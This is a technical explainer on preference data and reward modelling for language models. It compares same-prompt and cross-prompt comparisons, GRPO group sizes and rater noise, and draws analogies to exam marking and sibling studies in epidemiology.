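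However, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that training fluctuated more with two responses per question than with four or eight, and attributed this to calculating the mean and standard deviation from so few responses. This doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, since training can fluctuate and still produce a good model.

Pairs also waste more hard prompts than larger groups do. When the answers to a prompt are all wrong or all right, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 5%, this happens in about 90% of pairs but only 44% of groups of sixteen.

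### Comparing responses within a group

A developer can also combine the two approaches by having a judge compare the responses in a group in pairs and using each response's share of wins as its reward. This avoids tied scores, but it brings back the distractions of side-by-side judging and requires many comparisons. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, or 240 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

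A response's reward then depends on the rest of its group, which changes what the algorithm learns. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO trains the model to produce responses that beat the others in their group. Every win is another response's loss, so the group's total never rises, even if all the responses improve. The algorithm still favours responses that tend to win, which is what the developer wants.

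If the developer adds the win rate to another reward, such as one for correctness, GRPO gives the win rate $n/(n-1)$ times its intended weight, where $n$ is the number of responses to the prompt. The factor is 2 for a pair and 1.07 for sixteen responses. Training may also fail to settle if the judge's preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

For some rewards, subtraction within the group removes what the developer wanted to encourage. Suppose two responses each get a bonus for being different from the other. The bonus is the same for both, so it cancels just as shared noise would, and GRPO can't distinguish two different good answers from one good answer given twice. A larger group keeps some of the bonus, but always less than half.

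Gao and colleagues tested this with survey questions, where they wanted a model to give each answer as often as people do. With two responses per question, GRPO made the model settle on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. When they instead credited each response for what it added to the group's reward, rather than for beating the other response, the error fell to 0.08.

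## What is lost by comparing only responses to the same prompt?

Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes shared quality along with shared noise. If a model writes good recipes and poor contracts, raters' choices will never reveal this when they only compare recipes with recipes and contracts with contracts. Their choices reflect only the difference between the two responses, which may be small if the same model wrote both.

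People's choices between similar responses can be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair were equally hard and nobody called a tie, that would mean people picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

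Developers can make responses to the same prompt differ more by collecting them from several models. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes sampling from Qwen models of different sizes, partly because diverse responses are easier for people to judge.

### The case for crossing prompts

Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts as another way to widen the gap. A rater might see a request for a recipe and a question about a contract, each with one response, and pick the response that answers its prompt better. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the quality of each response, so it works for such pairs too.

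They calculated that 67% of labels for same-prompt pairs are correct when the rater's consistency multiplied by the standard deviation of quality is 1, but this looks like a slip. The difference in quality between two independent responses has twice the variance of a single response's quality, so their formula gives about 72.5%. The 67% figure would be right if the difference itself had a variance of 1. Either way, more than a quarter of the labels are wrong.

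Responses to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than responses to the same prompt. One reason is that some prompts get better responses than others. The other is that quality varies more on some prompts than on others. Suppose its standard deviation is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. The gap in quality between two responses then has a standard deviation of 1.41 if both answer the first prompt and 4.24 if both answer the second, which averages 2.83. If the two responses answer different prompts, it is 3.16.

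Sun and colleagues prove that raters label cross-prompt pairs correctly at least as often as same-prompt pairs. The proof assumes that the distribution of response quality is symmetric and single-peaked, and that only its centre and width differ between prompts. It also assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the difference in quality between the two responses, and rises with that difference at a diminishing rate. For example, if quality has a variance of 1 within each prompt, and the prompts' average quality also has a variance of 1, comparing across prompts raises the share of correct labels from 72.5% to about 78%.

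They then tested the idea on six language models (three base models and a fine-tuned version of each) and two public sets of prompts, with 40,000 labels in the main experiments. Each reward model had to pick the best of 500 responses to a new prompt. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs.

The advantage of crossing prompts depended on how alike the same-prompt responses were. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often produced a reward model that was no help at all, and crossing prompts made a large difference. It made little difference when they paired the best response with the worst.

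Sun and colleagues also report that randomly chosen same-prompt pairs were about as close in quality as pairs of middle-ranked responses, so the problem would be common in practice. This is surprising because, if quality followed a bell curve, two random responses would be about 4.6 times as far apart, on average, as the middle two of ten.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) let an algorithm choose which pairs to label. Ten responses to each of 500 prompts make 22,500 same-prompt pairs but more than 12 million cross-prompt pairs, so the algorithm has far more to choose from. Comparing responses across prompts improved the results in most cases for every selection method they tried.

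Their analysis also explains why a correct label can teach the reward model little. A comparison is most informative when the responses differ a lot in the features that the reward model uses but the winner isn't obvious beforehand. A chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player because the result is predictable. If the reward model had only one feature to learn about, the most informative pair would have the better response scoring about 2.4 points higher and winning 92% of the time.

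### Raters whose standards shift

Both sets of experiments used a simulated rater. The researchers treated an existing reward model's scores as the responses' true quality and randomly flipped some labels, more often for pairs close in quality. The simulated rater applied the same standard to every response, whatever the prompt. The experiments therefore lacked the noise that same-prompt comparison removes, and they measured the benefit of comparing across prompts without its main drawback.

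The simulated rater may also exaggerate the benefit. Most reward models learn from choices between responses to the same prompt, so their scores include an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If the simulated rater had learned this way, those constants would look like differences in quality between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found large differences between prompts in reward models' scores but almost none in people's ratings of the same responses.

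No published study appears to have repeated these experiments with human raters. The nearest evidence comes from school exams. Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, split a mathematics exam into two halves worth 50 marks each. The second half was about 5 marks harder, judging by the scores of the 16,345 pupils who had taken the exam. Six experienced markers then each compared 50 pairs of one pupil's answers to the first half and another pupil's answers to the second. They chose the better set of answers overall, without seeing the marks.

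When both pupils had the same mark, the markers chose the one with the harder questions about 80% of the time, so they did allow for difficulty. But their allowance was worth only 3.4 marks (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 4.3), which left pupils with the easier questions an undeserved advantage of about 1.6 marks. Adding more markers like these would not remove this advantage.

Good and Cresswell (1988), in *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations*, found a similar pattern when examiners set grade boundaries. More candidates reached each grade on the easy parts of an exam than on the hard ones. People seem to correct for difficulty, but not by enough. They may do worse with chatbot prompts, since a recipe and a contract have much less in common than two halves of a mathematics exam.

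### When does crossing prompts help?

Suppose one rater judges both responses, so general leniency cancels in either design. Four variances then matter:

- $w$ is the variance of true quality among responses to the same prompt.
- $b$ is the variance of average quality between prompts.
- $u$ is the unshared noise on each response.
- $p$ is the variance of the rater's shifts in standard from prompt to prompt, including the rater's own reactions to particular prompts.

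If all of these are independent, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Variance of the quality gap | Variance of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | $2w$ | $2u$ |
| Different prompts | $2(w + b)$ | $2(u + p)$ |

Crossing prompts gives a better ratio of signal to noise if

$$\frac{w + b}{u + p} > \frac{w}{u}$$

Multiplying out gives $uw + ub > uw + wp$, and therefore

$$\frac{b}{p} > \frac{w}{u}$$

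Comparing responses across prompts adds $b$ to the signal and $p$ to the noise. This helps if the ratio of $b$ to $p$ is higher than the signal-to-noise ratio of the same-prompt pair. In the simulations $p$ was zero, so any difference between prompts added signal without adding noise. The condition is also easy to meet when $w$ is tiny, which is consistent with the large benefit for the middle-ranked pairs.

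The next table assumes that $w$ and $u$ are both 1 and that all variables are normally distributed. A rater who compares responses to the same prompt is then right 75% of the time.

| $b$ | $p$ | Right when comparing across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 70% |
| 0 | 1 | 70% |

In Sunkavalli's audit of AI essay judges, $w$ was 13,716 and $u$ was 5,348, a ratio of 2.56. The variance between prompts was 836, but the audit can't separate real differences between the essays from shifts in standard that all the judges shared. The judges' individual reactions to prompts add 245 to $p$. Even if all 836 came from real differences, comparing essays across prompts would raise the ratio only to 2.60, and it would lower the ratio if more than about 7% of the 836 came from shifts in standard.

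The answer changes if the responses are more alike. Two responses from one model might have only a quarter of the essay variance. In that case, comparing responses across prompts would help as long as the shift in standard made up less than about half of the 836.

The condition counts all quality as equally useful, but a reward model mostly has to choose between responses to one prompt. If a rater prefers a recipe to an explanation of a contract, the reward model might learn that clear steps are good, which will help it choose between two recipes. Or it might learn only that recipes beat contracts, which won't. Suppose a share $f$ of the between-prompt signal carries over and the rest acts as noise. The condition becomes

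$$\frac{fb}{p + (1 - f)b} > \frac{w}{u}$$

If $w$ equals $u$ and the rater's standard never shifts, more than half of the between-prompt signal has to carry over to choices within a prompt. This version is pessimistic, because a reward model with enough data may learn to treat the topic separately. Enough did carry over in Sun and colleagues' simulations, since they tested the reward models on choices within a prompt.

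### Prompts with nothing to connect them

Comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with each response as a dot and each comparison as a line between two dots. If raters compare only responses to the same prompt, no line connects responses to different prompts. With one pair per prompt, 40,000 comparisons make 40,000 disconnected pairs. This is why the reward model has a free constant for each prompt.

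A reward model nevertheless puts every response on one scale, because it works from features of the text. In the simplest case analysed by Shen and colleagues, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and a choice depends only on how the two responses' features differ. If one response to a prompt contains two factual errors and another contains none, choices between such responses can show how much an error lowers the reward, and the model can apply the same penalty to responses to any prompt.

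Two responses to the same prompt share features of that prompt, such as being about contract law, so the difference between them on those features is zero. Comparing the responses therefore doesn't affect the weights the model gives these features, which depend on how training started and on what else the model learned. This doesn't matter when a developer picks the best of several responses to a prompt, but it does when the developer has a person check every response that scores below 3, because responses on one topic may get low scores for no good reason.

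Exam boards do link separate tests. *Comparing the simplified pairs method* describes a procedure in which judges compare scripts from two tests and a Bradley-Terry model places all the scripts on one scale. Developers could likewise add cross-prompt pairs to their same-prompt data. Linking 40,000 prompts without relying on shared features would take at least 39,999 such pairs, and each pair would include the rater's shift in standard between prompts. For example, Benton and colleagues' markers would have misplaced the two halves of the exam relative to each other by about 1.6 marks however many pairs they compared.

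Same-prompt choices also don't show which prompts matter most. In an example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), one model wins on two of three prompts through better style, while the other wins on the third by avoiding a dangerous medical error. Counting wins favours the first model, although most people would want the second. The paper proves that no training method using only same-prompt choices can always find the best model, because people with different views about such trade-offs can make exactly the same choices.

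In principle, the Bradley-Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often people choose it. But if one response contains a spelling mistake or a medical error, nearly everyone would choose the other, so the two errors would look equally serious. Most datasets also contain only one choice per pair, which gives no win rate.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another to the same prompt. This gives the differences between responses a common unit across prompts. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took raters roughly 6% to 10% longer than plain choices. Some raters name larger sums than others, so they divided each rater's figures by their standard deviation, an adjustment that plain choices don't need. Each sum still measures only the difference between two responses, so it doesn't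 show how good the responses to a prompt are in general.

They also tracked 100 held-out examples while training a model with direct preference optimization. The average fit improved, but 27% of the examples ended up with a worse fit than before training. Training therefore sacrifices the fit on some prompts to improve it on others. This isn't necessarily bad, since some of the labels were probably wrong.

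### Faults that both responses share

If both responses to a legal question cite the same invented court case, and this lowers each score by three points, the penalties cancel out. The rater then chooses on style or completeness, and the recorded choice looks the same as one between two excellent answers.

Two responses from the same model are likely to share faults that come from gaps in its knowledge, and comparing them can penalise a fault only when exactly one of them has it. If each response to a prompt has the fault with probability $\phi$, independently of the other, this happens with probability $2\phi(1 - \phi)$. Once more than half the responses have the fault, this probability falls as the fault becomes more common: it is 50% when half the responses have the fault, 18% when 90% do, and 2% when 99% do.

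An absolute score can include a penalty for a fault even when every response has it. The developer can then see the problem, but training may not fix it, because subtracting the group's average in the last step cancels the shared penalty. The model also needs to learn from an example without the fault. A second model can provide one if it doesn't make the same mistake, which is another reason to draw responses from several models.

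### What sibling studies reveal about unshared bias

Epidemiologists face a similar trade-off when they compare brothers and sisters. Suppose they want to know whether taking paracetamol for many days in pregnancy causes ADHD in the child. Mothers who have ADHD themselves may take more of it, and may also pass on a genetic risk. Researchers can instead compare two children of one mother who took the drug in only one of the pregnancies. Frisell, Öberg and colleagues (2012), in *Sibling comparison designs*, note that such a comparison is free from confounding by anything the siblings share. (A confounder is a third factor that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome.)

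Consistent errors cancel too. *Maternal body mass index in early pregnancy and autism in offspring* explains that comparing a woman's children accounts for error in her reported weight if she misreports it the same way in every pregnancy, but not if she misreports it in only one. Similarly, comparing one rater's scores for two responses cancels the rater's general leniency, but not a lapse of attention while scoring one of them.

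Frisell and colleagues showed that confounders siblings don't share bias a sibling comparison more severely than an ordinary one. A fever in one pregnancy might be such a confounder. If siblings are less alike in the confounder than in the suspected cause, the sibling comparison is always more biased than the ordinary one.

The same arithmetic applies to responses. Take quality as the thing that the developer wants to measure and a preference for length as the bias. Let $\rho_q$ be the correlation between the qualities of two responses to the same prompt, and $\rho_l$ the correlation between the bonuses they get for length. Moving from cross-prompt to same-prompt pairs multiplies the variance of the length bias, relative to the variance of quality, by

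$$\frac{1 - \rho_l}{1 - \rho_q}$$

Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.75 between responses to the same prompt, while the length bonus has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. Across prompts, the bonus has a quarter of the variance of quality. Within a prompt, it has 80%, because the comparison removes three quarters of the variance in quality but only a fifth of the variance in the bonus. If responses to the same prompt are instead more alike in length than in quality, comparing them reduces the bias relative to quality. A developer would have to measure both correlations to know which case applies.

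Random error also weighs more within pairs. Gustavson, Torvik and colleagues (2024), in *Familial confounding or measurement error?*, simulated families in which the suspected cause really did affect the outcome and no confounder existed. If the measurement of the cause has reliability $R$ and the siblings' measured values have a correlation of $\rho$, the reliability of the difference between siblings is

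$$\frac{R - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

When a measure has a reliability of 0.8 and siblings' scores correlate at 0.6, the difference between siblings has a reliability of only 0.5. When both were 0.6, the siblings didn't truly differ, and the estimated effect fell to zero. Researchers can easily misread such a drop as proof that something in the family had caused the original association. With a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.4 and 2,000 pairs, about 90% of the simulated samples gave statistically significant evidence of family confounding that wasn't there.

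For ratings, the formula applies only to the unshared part of the error, because the shared part cancels. But the same caution is needed when a difference between two kinds of response shrinks once raters compare them on the same prompt. The original difference may have come from the prompts, or the smaller gaps between responses may have left more of the result to noise.

Some of the bias can be corrected. *Co-Twin Control Models* reports that adjusting for a measured confounder also reduces the bias from an unmeasured one, by an amount that depends on how strongly the two are correlated. A developer can't easily measure how thorough a response looks, but can count its words. Correcting for length should remove more of the bias when length is more strongly correlated with how thorough the response looks.
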